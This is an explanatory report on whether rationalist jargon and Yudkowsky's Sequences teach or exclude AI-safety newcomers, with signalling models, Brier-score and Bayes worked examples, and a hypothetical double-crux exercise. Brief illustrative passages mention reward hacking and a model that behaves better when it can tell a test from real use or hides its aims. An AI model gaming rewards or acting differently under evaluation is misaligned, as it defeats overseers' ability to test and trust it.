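# Rationalist Vocabulary and the Sequences in AI Safety: Do They Teach Newcomers or Keep Them Out?

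## The rationalist vocabulary, the Sequences and their place in AI safety

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Some people in the field talk about "updating" on evidence, finding the "crux" of a disagreement and "steelmanning" views they reject, and they often refer to the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning. Both the vocabulary and the essays came from the rationalist community, a loose group that formed around the internet forum LessWrong in the late 2000s to learn to think more accurately.

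That community treats the Sequences as canonical, meaning that members expect each other to know them and may refer to them without explanation. Defenders say the vocabulary and essays teach newcomers to match their confidence to the evidence and to take opposing views seriously. Critics say the vocabulary and essays mainly show who belongs, and that they put off capable people who have no other reason to learn them.

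### What the Sequences are

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, wrote the Sequences because he wanted more people to work on the dangers of AI. In 2000 he and two others had founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at first to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By 2003, according to MIRI, he had realised that such a system might not share human values, and the institute turned to that problem. Few people joined him. After some years he decided to explain the basics he thought people needed before the arguments about AI could make sense, such as probability and the common biases of human judgment. MIRI's history lists the resulting essays among his "field-building efforts".

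The Sequences first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Yudkowsky recalls on his website that he posted every day from August 2007 to May 2009 because he thought a daily deadline would make him write faster. According to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, he founded LessWrong in March 2009 and moved his old posts there as its initial content. According to LessWrong's reference page *Original Sequences*, he had arranged about half of those posts into themed series, which gave the Sequences their name.

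The four series that LessWrong treated as the core deal with how beliefs relate to the world, explanations that explain nothing, changing one's mind, and reductionism, the idea that complex things consist of simpler parts. Other series cover evolution, quantum physics, language and morality. A typical essay illustrates one habit of thought with a short story. In an example from LessWrong's summaries of *Rationality*, an English professor calls a famous writer "post-utopian". Yudkowsky advises asking what one would expect to observe if that were true. If one would expect nothing in particular, the label may be meaningless.

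In 2015 Rob Bensinger edited the essays into an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. It has 333 essays in 26 sequences, all listed on LessWrong's *Rationality* page. In the discussion under Bensinger's 2015 release post, one of the people who produced the book put its length at about 600,000 words. That is roughly the length of *War and Peace*, or forty hours of reading at 250 words a minute, though the average essay is only about 1,800 words. The full set of blog posts from those years has over 900,000 words by one count.

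The size of the Sequences is itself an obstacle. *PSA*, a LessWrong post, describes new users who vaguely meant to read them but never started because they thought the essays had to be read in order. Its author polled eight people who had read the Sequences, and seven said the order did not matter much. There is also a shorter official selection of about fifty essays.

The link to AI is looser than this history might suggest. None of the 26 sequence titles mentions it. Under *Read the Sequences*, a recommendation on the EA Forum, one commenter could find no sequence about AI risk and named several later introductions as better places to start. Another replied that the main purpose had always been to pass on the reasoning behind the worry about AI, and that every second or third post in the later half is plainly about alignment (getting an AI system to do what people intend). Both have a point.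 "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", for instance, imagines a device that can make any concrete statement come true and works through the difficulty of getting what one actually wants from it, which is the alignment problem without a computer. But Yudkowsky was writing more than a decade before today's language models, and readers will learn almost nothing from him about how to train or test one.

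### How the words reached AI safety

In the preface to *Rationality*, dated February 2015, Yudkowsky says that his largest mistake as a teacher was to write about theory when the hard part was practice, and that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) was working to fix this.

CFAR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, grew out of MIRI and teaches reasoning techniques at residential workshops that last four and a half days. *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* quotes an account in which Yudkowsky found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk, and Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered in 2011 to look for a solution. EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* page records that she founded CFAR the next year with Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch. Some of the techniques come from academic psychology, and CFAR invented others, including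 Double Crux. In Double Crux, two people who disagree look for a belief that both their positions depend on, then argue about that belief instead.

In December 2016 CFAR turned its attention to AI safety. It hoped to reach, among others, students in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking works in a subject as confusing as AI safety. CFAR's *Official Records* list a grant from MIRI for programmes aimed at AI safety researchers. By June 2022 CFAR had also received over $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism, and over $300,000 from Effective Altruism Funds.

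CFAR (2025) claims "a significant role in the formation of the rationality and AI safety communities" between 2012 and 2020. The claim comes from a fundraising post, so it deserves some caution, but the same few people and funders do appear in all of these organisations. After some quiet years, CFAR resumed its main workshops in November 2025, and *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Davis_Kingsley and pregreene) announced another for autumn 2026. On its return, CFAR also asked to be called "A Center" rather than "the Center", because it did not want to look like "the one canonical locus" of the subject.

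The vocabulary also entered AI safety through effective altruism. In 2025, MIRI said it was asking for donations on the EA Forum partly because the effective altruist, rationalist and AI safety communities "share so much history". According to *Read the Sequences*, many people who do valuable work in effective altruism first came across it through Yudkowsky's essays or his Harry Potter fan fiction. But the post was a response to newer members, especially those who had joined through a university group, who tended to dismiss the rationalist material as weird or unimportant.

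The rationalist vocabulary may be absent from other parts of the field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but credits a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with providing a technical agenda. The five problems in that paper have names like "reward hacking" (a system finds a way to score well without doing the task) and "safe exploration". These are engineering terms, and machine-learning researchers can work on the problems without using rationalist terms such as "crux". Research on AI ethics, which deals more with fairness and accountability in systems already in use, has separate intellectual roots and a separate vocabulary. Many engineers also read LessWrong, however, so a person's job title is a poor guide to the words they use.

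Some researchers outside the rationalist tradition regard its values, as well as its vocabulary, as particular to one community. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes the values of people worried about extinction from AI as "deeply embedded in the particular subculture that gave rise to it", and adds that long abstract arguments built on several hypotheticals will only ever appeal to some people. The paper says the same of every value system, so this is less of a criticism than it may sound. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) instead proposes turning informal customs, such as sharing ideas on forums, into formal rules that would let outsiders check and challenge a claim.

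### Five terms and a translation

To *steelman* a view one disagrees with is to state its strongest version, the opposite of attacking a straw man. A *crux* is a belief that one could not give up without also changing one's mind about the question in dispute. To *update* is to change how probable one thinks a claim is, in proportion to new evidence. An *epistemic status* is a note, usually at the top of a post, on how sure the author is and how much work went into the claims. *Inferential distance* is how much background a listener still needs to understand an argument.

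The terms have mixed origins. "Update" comes from Bayesian statistics, which deals with revising beliefs, and one of the original essays is titled "Update Yourself Incrementally". "Inferential distance" goes back to another of the essays, "Expecting Short Inferential Distances". CFAR's workshops did much to popularize "crux".

Suppose a newcomer at an AI company suggests releasing a model because it has passed its safety tests. A colleague who has spent years on LessWrong writes back: "Epistemic status: shaky. The test results made me update towards release, and I can steelman the case for it. My crux is whether the model could tell a test from real use, but there's some inferential distance there."

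In ordinary English the message might read, "I'm not sure about this. The test results make release look safer to me than before, and I can give you the best argument for it, but I still lean against it. I would change my mind if I learned that the model couldn't tell a test from real use. To see why that matters you need some background, so stop me if I skip a step."

The plain version is longer than the original, at 68 words to 38, but the newcomer can answer it. Each term needs a closer look to determine whether the plain version loses some of the original's meaning.

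### Calibration and the Brier score

When rationalists say that their methods improve judgment, they often mean calibration, the match between stated confidence and results. Someone is well calibrated at 70% if about 70% of the claims they held with that confidence turn out to be true. This can only be judged over many claims.

The usual measure of forecasting is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes:

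$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability a person gave the $i$-th claim, and $o_i$ is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

In a hypothetical test, three people estimate the probability that the answer is yes for each of twenty yes-or-no questions. The answer to ten of them is yes. Ana knows nothing about the subject and says 50% every time. Ben, who knows it well, says 90% on ten questions, nine of which have the answer yes, and 10% on the other ten, one of which does. Carla knows as much as Ben and sorts the questions the same way, but she is overconfident and says 100% and 0%.

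| | Stated probability | Proved true | Calibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% on all twenty | 10 of 20 | Perfect | 0.25 |
| Ben | 90% on ten, 10% on ten | 9 of 10, 1 of 10 | Perfect | 0.09 |
| Carla | 100% on ten, 0% on ten | 9 of 10, 1 of 10 | Overconfident | 0.10 |

Eighteen of Ben's answers miss by 0.1 and add 0.01 each, and the other two miss by 0.9 and add 0.81 each. The total is 1.80, and dividing by twenty gives a score of 0.09. Carla is exactly right eighteen times and completely wrong twice, so she scores 2 divided by 20, or 0.10.

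Ana and Ben are equally well calibrated, and the whole difference between their scores comes from what Ben knows. Carla is worse calibrated than Ana and still beats her easily. The arithmetic behind this is a standard identity:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the confidence a person stated and how often the claims proved true, with answers grouped by stated confidence. Resolution measures how well the person separated the claims that proved true from the rest, which depends on knowledge. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and here it is 0.25 for everyone. Ben's score is 0 − 0.16 + 0.25, and Carla's is 0.01 − 0.16 + 0.25.

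This matters for any claim that training works. A month of reading about the subject of the questions would improve most people's Brier scores but might not change their calibration. CFAR headed part of its 2016 announcement "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting", which is a decent statement of the ideal, but a teacher can't tell from a better Brier score alone whether students have learned to judge their own confidence or just learned some facts.

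### Teaching, exclusion and plain words

Open-mindedness is a readiness to consider opposing views fairly and to change one's mind. People easily confuse it with friendliness to newcomers, but a group can have either without the other. For example, the members of a seminar can take any idea seriously and still make a first-time visitor feel stupid, while a congregation can welcome every stranger and never reconsider a belief.

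Yudkowsky wanted readers of the Sequences to be able to say "oops" and drop a bad theory, but he also made a point of calling some ideas, such as homeopathy, stupid. In his 2015 preface, he still thought that ridicule can wake people up. But he counted the discourtesy as one of his five big mistakes, and wrote that he had come to take more seriously the risk of communities where outsiders' low-status views meet with "open mockery and contempt". Whether rationalists change their minds more readily than other people is a separate question from whether newcomers feel despised, so survey evidence on one would not settle the other.

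The dispute in the field is partly about whether the words and the essays teach people to reason better or mostly keep some people out, though they could easily do both. The *Announcement* of the ebook's release explains that the editors chose the title to "filter for readers" with an interest in, or at least a tolerance for, "weird intellectual topics". Other barriers were unintentional. One reader, who had thought of buying the book for people he knew, complained under the release post that an early essay mentions "probability distributions" without explaining them and that chapter titles such as "Bayesian Judo" would mean nothing to a stranger. Bensinger agreed that the technical language needed work and promised a glossary in future editions.

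The dispute is also about whether people who stopped using the special words might lose precision, or might gain colleagues without losing anything. When CFAR published a new mission statement in 2016, a commenter on CFAR's post called it "extremely jargon-heavy" and expected it to put off some of the people the organisation wanted, even with links to explanations. Rationalists have argued over this among themselves for years, and LessWrong's *Terminology / Jargon (meta)* page collects posts on it going back well over a decade. One of the original essays, "Taboo Your Words", offers a way to test a term by banning it from the conversation and seeing whether the speaker can still make the point.

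## Three ways shared words and texts can affect newcomers

Shared vocabulary teaches if a newcomer who learns the word "crux" starts looking for cruxes. It works as a signal if colleagues trust the newcomer more for using the word, whether or not the newcomer looks for cruxes. It screens people out if the newcomer finds it tiresome and goes to work on something else. All three can happen in the same office, and even to the same person, so this section explains how each would come about before the report turns to the evidence.

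### Teaching

A word can help teach a habit by naming it, reminding people to practise it, and letting others ask for it. For example, two colleagues might disagree about whether to spend a month building a new safety test for a model, each with a dozen reasons. Someone asks the sceptic, "What's your crux?" The sceptic replies that the model has probably seen similar questions in training, so a good score would prove nothing. The colleagues can now check whether that's true. If the questions turn out to be new, the sceptic, having called this the crux, should change their mind.

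A group with a short name for the question "What would change your mind?" may ask it more often, even though the full wording might have worked as well. Someone who has been asked it in several meetings may start asking it when thinking alone.

*Sapir-Whorf for Rationalists*, a LessWrong post on how ways of speaking affect thought, describes a change of this kind. Its author practised Nonviolent Communication, a method of raising complaints without blaming anyone, for four or five hours over a couple of weeks. Sentences such as "You betrayed me" then began to feel slightly wrong in a way that became hard to ignore. This is one person's account, and the hours of practice probably mattered more than any term. The account gives no reason to think reading a definition of "steelman" would have a similar effect.

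In *Against jargon* (2017), the philosopher Amanda Askell lists six drawbacks of new terms. She allows that naming a central idea can make a community easier to join, because newcomers can see that there is something to learn, but she doubts that this holds for minor ideas. Names can also hinder learning, because people tend to assume that a named concept is precise and that everyone means the same thing by it, so they may talk past each other without noticing. A name can also make old advice look like a discovery. Askell invents the word "glopping" for debating while someone is emotional or defensive. "Avoid glopping" sounds new, though most people have heard the advice before.

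### Signalling

Shared words can act as a signal, because some phrases are good evidence of what a person has been reading. The blog Nintil lists several that point to LessWrong, including "aspiring rationalist" and "Pascal's Mugging" (a thought experiment about tiny chances of enormous payoffs), and advises readers to be more confident of the connection if they see many together. A colleague who hears such a phrase can reasonably skip some explanations.

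Inferring that someone reasons well because they have read the same things as you is a much bigger step. Someone can say "I've updated" after every meeting and never change a plan. If colleagues trust that person's judgment because of the word, they are trusting someone who lacks the habit it describes. People can also trust someone less for not knowing a word. Askell points out that when two communities have separate vocabularies, members of each may doubt the other's competence for not knowing their terms.

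Newcomers can send such signals without pretending. The economist Michael Spence noted in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that students need not think of themselves as signalling when they get an education. They get it because employers pay more for it. A newcomer may likewise pick up "crux" because conversations go better afterwards.

The University of Stirling's *Jargon* separates clarity-enhancing terms such as "loss aversion", which name a concept that has no other name, from identity-reinforcing terms, which are harder to understand than an available alternative. This distinction helps a writer choose between two words, but even the clearest available term can work as a signal. A listener who hears "loss aversion" can also infer that the speaker has probably read some behavioural economics.

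### Screening

Learning a vocabulary takes time, and not knowing it can make people feel stupid. Some will leave as a result, even if nobody wants them to. A commenter on *Sapir-Whorf for Rationalists* wrote that a community will look inaccessible and elitist if its discussions are full of terms that are hard to search for and everyone treats this as normal. A reader who gets that impression can close the page without anyone on the forum knowing.

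Spence described a similar problem in hiring. An employer's beliefs about a group of people may drive them into another line of work, and then the employer never gets the experience that might correct those beliefs. Suppose the senior staff of an AI safety organisation assume that people who haven't read the Sequences can't think clearly about AI risk. If those people go elsewhere, the staff may never see evidence that the assumption is wrong.

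### When a requirement sorts people

Spence wanted to know when an employer could learn something about an applicant from a degree. To isolate the signal, he assumed that education has no effect on productivity. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. An amount of education $y$ costs the less productive workers $y$ and the more productive ones only $y/2$, counting time and effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ of education and 1 to everyone else.

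Reaching $y^*$ therefore raises anyone's pay by 1. The less productive workers won't bother if it costs them more than that, so $y^* > 1$. The more productive workers will do it if their cost is lower than the gain, so $y^*/2 < 1$. Both hold when

$$1 < y^* < 2$$

Within that range only the more productive workers get the education, and the employer's belief about what it means comes true.

The same reasoning applies to any requirement that is supposed to separate committed newcomers from uncommitted ones:

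$$\text{cost to the committed} < \text{benefit of meeting it} < \text{cost to the uncommitted}$$

If the benefit differs between people, each person's cost has to be compared with their own benefit.

A requirement that satisfies the condition can still be wasteful. If half the workers in Spence's example were in each group and nobody signalled, the employer would pay everyone 1.5. With signalling, the productive workers earn 2 but spend more than 0.5 on education, so even they end up worse off.

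A requirement can also persist when it doesn't help distinguish one person from another. In another version of the example, everyone gets the education because the employer assumes the worst of people without it, so the employer learns nothing from seeing that someone has it. Similarly, if everyone in an office had read the Sequences because everyone else expected it, having read them would not set anyone apart.

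### A million words and a one-hour glossary

At 250 words a minute, Yudkowsky's original blog posts (rounded up to a million words) take about 67 hours to read, while a glossary of the main terms might take an hour.

Nadia and Owen are two hypothetical newcomers. Nadia cares a great deal about AI safety and enjoys the essays, so an hour of reading is only as burdensome to her as half an hour of dull work. Owen mainly wants a job in a growing field, and he finds an hour of reading as burdensome as an hour of dull work. Each would do up to fifty hours of dull work to be accepted as an insider.

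| | Cost to Nadia | Cost to Owen | Benefit to each | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays (67 hours) | 33 hours | 67 hours | 50 hours | Nadia |
| Glossary (1 hour) | Half an hour | 1 hour | 50 hours | Both |

Unlike the glossary, the essays separate Nadia from Owen. So would any reading list of between 50 and 100 hours, which is Spence's range multiplied by fifty. The 2015 ebook, at about forty hours, would be too short, because Owen would read it too. Within that range, as Spence put it, increases in the requirement improve the sorting "not one bit", so a ninety-hour list would pick out the same person as the essays but take another 23 hours of Nadia's time.

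The result also depends on the size of the reward. If jobs in the field became attractive enough for Owen to put in eighty hours, he would read the essays too. So the more a field rewards people for having read the Sequences, the weaker the evidence that those who have read them are committed.

Priya, an experienced engineer, cares as much as Nadia but has a demanding job and two small children. An hour of reading is as much of a burden to her as two hours of dull work, so the essays are equivalent to 134 hours of dull work, and she gives up. This is the critics' complaint in Spence's terms. A signal is informative only if it is less of a burden for people who have the desired quality, and Spence noted that a signal may work for some kinds of job but not for others. The essays may be a light burden for someone who would make a good philosopher and a heavy one for someone who would be good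 at training and testing models. They would then screen out some of the people the field most needs.

Another difference is that an employer can check a degree, but nobody can see whether a colleague has read the million words of the Sequences. Colleagues only hear the vocabulary and the occasional reference, both of which Owen could pick up from the glossary or a chatbot's summary. A few probing questions might catch him out, but in most conversations nobody asks them. So the essays can screen, mainly by affecting who decides to stay, but most of the signalling happens through words that are easy to imitate.

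### What happens when a signal gets cheap

People on The Motte, a forum that grew out of the community around the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex, have argued about this. The forum's glossary for newcomers defines "steelman", "prior" and about twenty other terms. One user strongly opposed it because it would let newcomers "perform acquaintance of the community far beyond where they're at". This user wanted a culture in which much could go unsaid, and worried that people would pick up its signs without having what those signs stood for. Others answered that the forum was supposed to value plain speech and that nobody should want to slow newcomers down.

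The objection has some force, but only if members had been using the words to tell who belonged to the group. If they just wanted to communicate, they would lose nothing when more people understood them. Either way, the glossary probably has little effect on teaching, because a definition tells a newcomer what a habit is called without giving them any practice at it.

LessWrong's developers have tried to make looking up a word nearly effortless. *JargonBot Beta Test* announced a feature in which a language model drafts explanations of difficult terms for a post's author to approve. Readers see the explanations by hovering over the word. The developers argue that an action that takes less than a second is very different from one that takes five to ten seconds. But they tried to keep the tool from explaining words like "bayesian" by default, because this would annoy long-term readers. They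 recognised that newcomers might want these explanations, and planned to adjust the level to the reader later.

Data from a freelance job site offer some evidence of how people respond when a signal becomes easy to produce. In April 2023 Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes a tailored cover letter with one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million applications from before and after. The correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the worker fell by 52%. Employers relied more on the site's reputation scores, which reflect past work there, and the correlation between those scores and being contacted rose by 22%. The researchers warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers.

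In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) built a Spence-style model with data from the same site to estimate what would happen if employers could learn nothing about ability from written applications. In their simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The actual effects may have been milder. Cui and colleagues found no evidence that the tool changed overall hiring or the share of jobs completed, though they call this a preliminary result.

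Cover letters differ from rationalist terms such as "crux" because writing a good letter took real effort, while learning the vocabulary never took much. Still, the shift to reputation scores should worry people who want to open up AI safety by making its language easier. If senior people stop learning anything from how applicants talk, they may rely more on personal recommendations, which newcomers are less likely to have.

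### Learning to talk as part of learning the work

The anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger thought that people often acquire a group's words and skills together. In their 1991 book, *Situated Learning*, they argued that people learn by joining a community of practice, a group that does something together and gets better at it by interacting regularly. Newcomers begin with small but real tasks and gradually take on more, a process the book calls legitimate peripheral participation. According to a passage in *Jean Lave, Etienne Wenger and communities of practice*, a guide on the education site infed, the purpose for newcomers is "to learn to talk as a key to legitimate peripheral participation", not to learn from talk instead of taking part.

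Lave's *Situating Learning in Communities of Practice* uses Alcoholics Anonymous as one of its examples. New members listen to experienced ones tell long, polished stories about their drinking and recovery. At a first meeting, a newcomer may only pick up a white chip, to show that they intend not to drink for the next 24 hours. Later, newcomers introduce themselves as alcoholics and describe their problems in their own terms. Nobody corrects them directly, but experienced members respond with their own stories, and over time the newcomers' accounts come to resemble those. In Lave's view, telling the story well is one of the skills of a nondrinking alcoholic, and it also shows the group that the speaker belongs.

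If "crux" works like this, it makes little sense to ask whether the word teaches or signals membership, because it can do both. An extract in Andy Matuschak's notes on *Situated Learning* lists coordinating work, preserving memories and signalling membership among the uses of talk within a shared practice. Wenger's later list of the features of communities of practice, reproduced in *The Community of Practice* (Holmes and Meyerhoff, 1999), includes both jargon that shortens communication and styles that display membership.

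But the theory offers defenders of the Sequences limited help, because it is about people who work together. Holmes and Meyerhoff treat regular interaction as one of the three defining features of a community of practice, and someone reading essays alone at home has none. Lave also describes a training programme for butchers in which supermarket managers put the apprentices on the wrapping machine, in a different room from the experienced butchers cutting meat. The apprentices officially belonged to the trade but couldn't see the work. A newcomer to AI safety who spends months on reading groups and forum posts, and never gets near an experiment, may be in a similar position. Lave and Wenger also saw a conflict between learning to know something and learning to display it when people learn mainly so that others can assess them.

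The theory has also been criticised for making communities sound kinder than they are. The infed guide cites Mark Tennant's complaint that Lave and Wenger failed to analyse power and access, and it notes that established members can make it very hard to get in. This matters because, according to a passage from Wenger in New Learning Online's *Wenger on Learning in Communities of Practice*, a community decides through its own practice, "not by other criteria", who counts as competent and who is an outsider. In Alcoholics Anonymous, whether members drink is a check that doesn't depend on how well they talk. For AI safety, the nearest equivalents are whether someone's predictions come true and whether their research holds up. Without such a check, a group could mistake fluency in its own way of speaking for good judgment.

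### What each mechanism predicts

The three mechanisms lead to different expectations about what happens to newcomers.

| | Skill | Retention | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Improves after people learn and practise the words, even on tests that don't use them | Higher among people who find the habits useful | People who get little out of the habits |
| Signalling | Doesn't improve, though colleagues trust fluent speakers more | Higher among fluent speakers, because they get more trust and more invitations | Capable people who don't talk like members |
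| Screening | Any difference is already there when people arrive | Low at first, when people face the cost, and higher if the cost falls | People with little time or patience for the material, whatever their ability |

Several likely findings would fit more than one row. If people who have read the Sequences reason better than people who haven't, the essays may have taught them to, or good reasoners may be more likely to finish a million words. The second explanation would be a selection effect, a difference that comes from who joined rather than what the group taught. It is hard to tell these explanations apart with a survey that questions people only once. Testing the same people before and after training helps, and choosing at random who gets the training helps even more.

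Retention is hard to interpret too. Fluent members might stay because they learned something, because others rewarded them for their fluency, or because they were keen from the start and picked up the language for that reason. A study of how newcomers' language changes could show that fluent members are more likely to stay and still not show why.

Giving every newcomer a good glossary would help a group distinguish these effects. If the vocabulary had been screening people out, more newcomers should stay, especially those with little time. If it had mainly signaled who belongs, established members should trust it less and look for another sign. If teaching depends on practice, skill should hardly change until newcomers also use the words in real disagreements. If Lave and Wenger are right, people who work alongside experienced researchers should gain fluency and skill together, while those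 who only read and talk should become fluent without getting much better at the work.

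## What steelman, crux and update say that plain words do not

A simple test of a special term is to replace it with ordinary words and see what meaning is lost. The result depends partly on who is speaking, because a term can have an exact meaning in a forecaster's notes and almost none at the end of a meeting.

### Update

Bayesian statistics has an exact rule for how far new evidence should move someone from their prior, the probability they gave a claim beforehand. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model behaves better when it can tell a test from real use. She then reads the model's written reasoning on one test and finds a remark that the situation looks artificial. She estimates that 60% of models with this flaw would produce such a remark, and 20% of models without it, so the evidence is three times likelier if the claim is true. Bayes' rule gives the new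 probability, with $H$ for the claim and $E$ for the evidence:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8} \approx 0.43$$

Counting gives the same answer. Of 100 such models, 20 would have the flaw, and 12 of those would produce the remark. Of the 80 without the flaw, 16 would also produce it. So 12 of the 28 models that produce the remark have the flaw, or about 43%.

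"I changed my mind" would be a poor translation of "I updated", because the researcher thought the flaw was unlikely and still thinks it is more likely absent than present. Shifts too small to reverse a conclusion are easy to overlook if one thinks only in terms of being right or wrong. Both "I updated" and "I now think it's more likely" cover such shifts, but the plain phrase also gives the direction of the change.

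"I went from 20% to 43%" is more informative than "I updated a lot" because a colleague can work out from it how strong the researcher took the evidence to be. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 43% is odds of about 3 to 4, so she must have treated the remark as three times as likely if the model has the flaw as if it doesn't. Had she gone from 20% to 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1, that figure would be sixteen times, and the colleague could ask whether one odd remark is really such strong evidence.

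People also overestimate how well they understand each other's words for probability. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Duncan Sabien retells a story about CIA analysts in the 1950s who all agreed to put the phrase "serious possibility" in a report, though the probabilities they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%.

"Did you update?" can be just as unclear. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark asked scholars who had run joint studies with their intellectual opponents whether either side had shifted its beliefs. About 34% said someone had, 24% said no one had, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. One of these scholars had learned when the collaborator's intuition holds and when their own does. Neither "I updated" nor a single percentage would describe that gain in knowledge.

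Giving a number can also make a speaker seem to know more than they do. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. Suppose you know that one side has a star and that three others might. You could reasonably answer 1/6 if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, and 4/6 if asked whether one could. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from this kind of ignorance rather than from chance, so a single probability may hide the most important part of it. Someone in that position could give a range, or say that the evidence makes the risk look higher but that they can't tell by how much.

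### Crux

People often translate "crux" as "main reason" or "key disagreement", and both are slightly wrong.

A crux is a belief that would change someone's conclusion if it proved false, so a person's main reason isn't always a crux. An engineer might want to delay a release mainly because the model failed a security test, but still want to wait after her team fixed the fault, because nobody has tested the model in languages other than English. A crux can also be something that nobody would offer as a reason. Her colleague, who favours release, may never have mentioned that the company can withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but he might change his mind at once if he learned that it couldn't.

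A key disagreement may not be a crux. Two people can argue for an hour about whether language models really understand text, then discover that the answer wouldn't change either person's view on whether to release a model. Looking for cruxes cuts such arguments short. It also gives people a reason to examine their own beliefs, which they know better than their opponent does.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, looks for the underlying "question each debate turns on". That phrase is a good plain alternative to "crux", but a crux belongs to a person, and two people in the same debate can have different ones.

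The exact translation of "crux" is "something that would change my mind". That's longer, but the difference often disappears in a full sentence. "Would that change your mind?" is one word shorter than "Is that a crux for you?" The noun is handier for lists and headings, but it already has an everyday meaning, the central point of something. A newcomer who hears "my crux is the security test" may take it to mean "my main point is the security test" and never realise they missed anything.

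Some rationalists think that cruxes are rare. On hard questions, they argue, most people's views rest on many considerations, and losing any one would make little difference. Their test is that if a conclusion can't be true unless some other claim is true, nobody should be more confident in the conclusion than in that claim. So someone who is 70% sure that a release should wait, but only 60% sure of one of the arguments for waiting, can't regard that argument as indispensable.

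That test is stricter than CFAR's definition, which only requires that losing the argument would change the person's mind. The same person might put the chance that the release should wait at 90% if the argument holds and 40% if it fails, or 70% overall. Losing the argument would then change their mind, even though the conclusion could still be true. The objection does apply when people use the word loosely, since someone who lists nine "cruxes" for an opinion is probably listing reasons for it, not points that would each change their mind.

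### Double crux, step by step

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a study in which forecasters and subject experts, eleven worried about AI and eleven sceptical, looked for each other's cruxes (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 2024). The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

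Leila, at 20%, and Tom, at 0.12%, are hypothetical members of the two groups. They follow the five steps in Sabien's chapter. All their other numbers are invented.

The first step is to find a disagreement, which can be just a difference in confidence. The second is to make it specific. Leila and Tom settle on a definition of "existential catastrophe", because she may have been including a permanent dictatorship while he was thinking only of extinction.

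In the third step, they each list their cruxes and look for one they share. Leila worries that AI systems will hide their aims, so she would be much less worried if developers had a reliable test for this by 2035. Tom would welcome the test, but his view doesn't depend on it. He thinks AI systems will need people to run power stations and chip factories for a very long time, and couldn't get rid of humanity without destroying themselves. Both he and Leila would be much more worried if machines could do all of this work alone by 2040.

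Sabien calls the fourth step "resonate". Leila and Tom imagine each question turning out either way, and check whether their views would really move.

| Question | Person | Chance of yes | Risk of catastrophe if yes | Risk of catastrophe if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be a reliable test for hidden aims by 2035? | Leila | 50% | 5% | 35% |
| | Tom | 80% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Will power stations and chip factories be able to run without people by 2040? | Leila | 75% | 25% | 5% |
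| | Tom | 0.5% | 20% | 0.02% |

Each row has to fit the person's overall forecast. Leila's first row does, because half of 5% plus half of 35% is 20%. In general, for a catastrophe $A$ and a possible crux $B$:

$$P(A) = P(B)\,P(A \mid B) + P(\text{not } B)\,P(A \mid \text{not } B)$$

The test for hidden aims is a crux for Leila but hardly matters to Tom. The question about factories is a double crux because they disagree about it, the answer would change both their estimates, and either answer would narrow the gap between them from almost twenty percentage points to about five or less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the files for repeating its analysis, includes a similar check. If a forecast stays at 3% whatever the answer to a question, learning the answer has no value for that forecast.

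The fifth step is to repeat the process. Leila and Tom now ask why she thinks automation on that scale is likely and he thinks it is almost impossible. At this point they should probably stop talking and read about robotics. A commenter under Sabien's chapter complained that people who practise double crux tend to search their own heads for the answer, like two people with no medical training debating whether a surgeon is cutting in the right place.

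Leila and Tom haven't reached agreement, but Sabien's aim is only for both to accept the same if-then statements. They nearly do: if machines can run the factories, the risk is 20% or more, and if they can't, it is 5% or less. Their disagreement about the end of the world is now about whether machines can run the factories.

According to *Why They Disagree*, months of structured discussion in the actual study produced little convergence. Yet both that paper and the study suggest that people disagree about AI risk mainly because they have different forecasts and ideas of cause and effect, rather than different moral values. Double crux should suit these disagreements best. So locating a disagreement may be much easier than settling it, especially if the evidence won't arrive for years.

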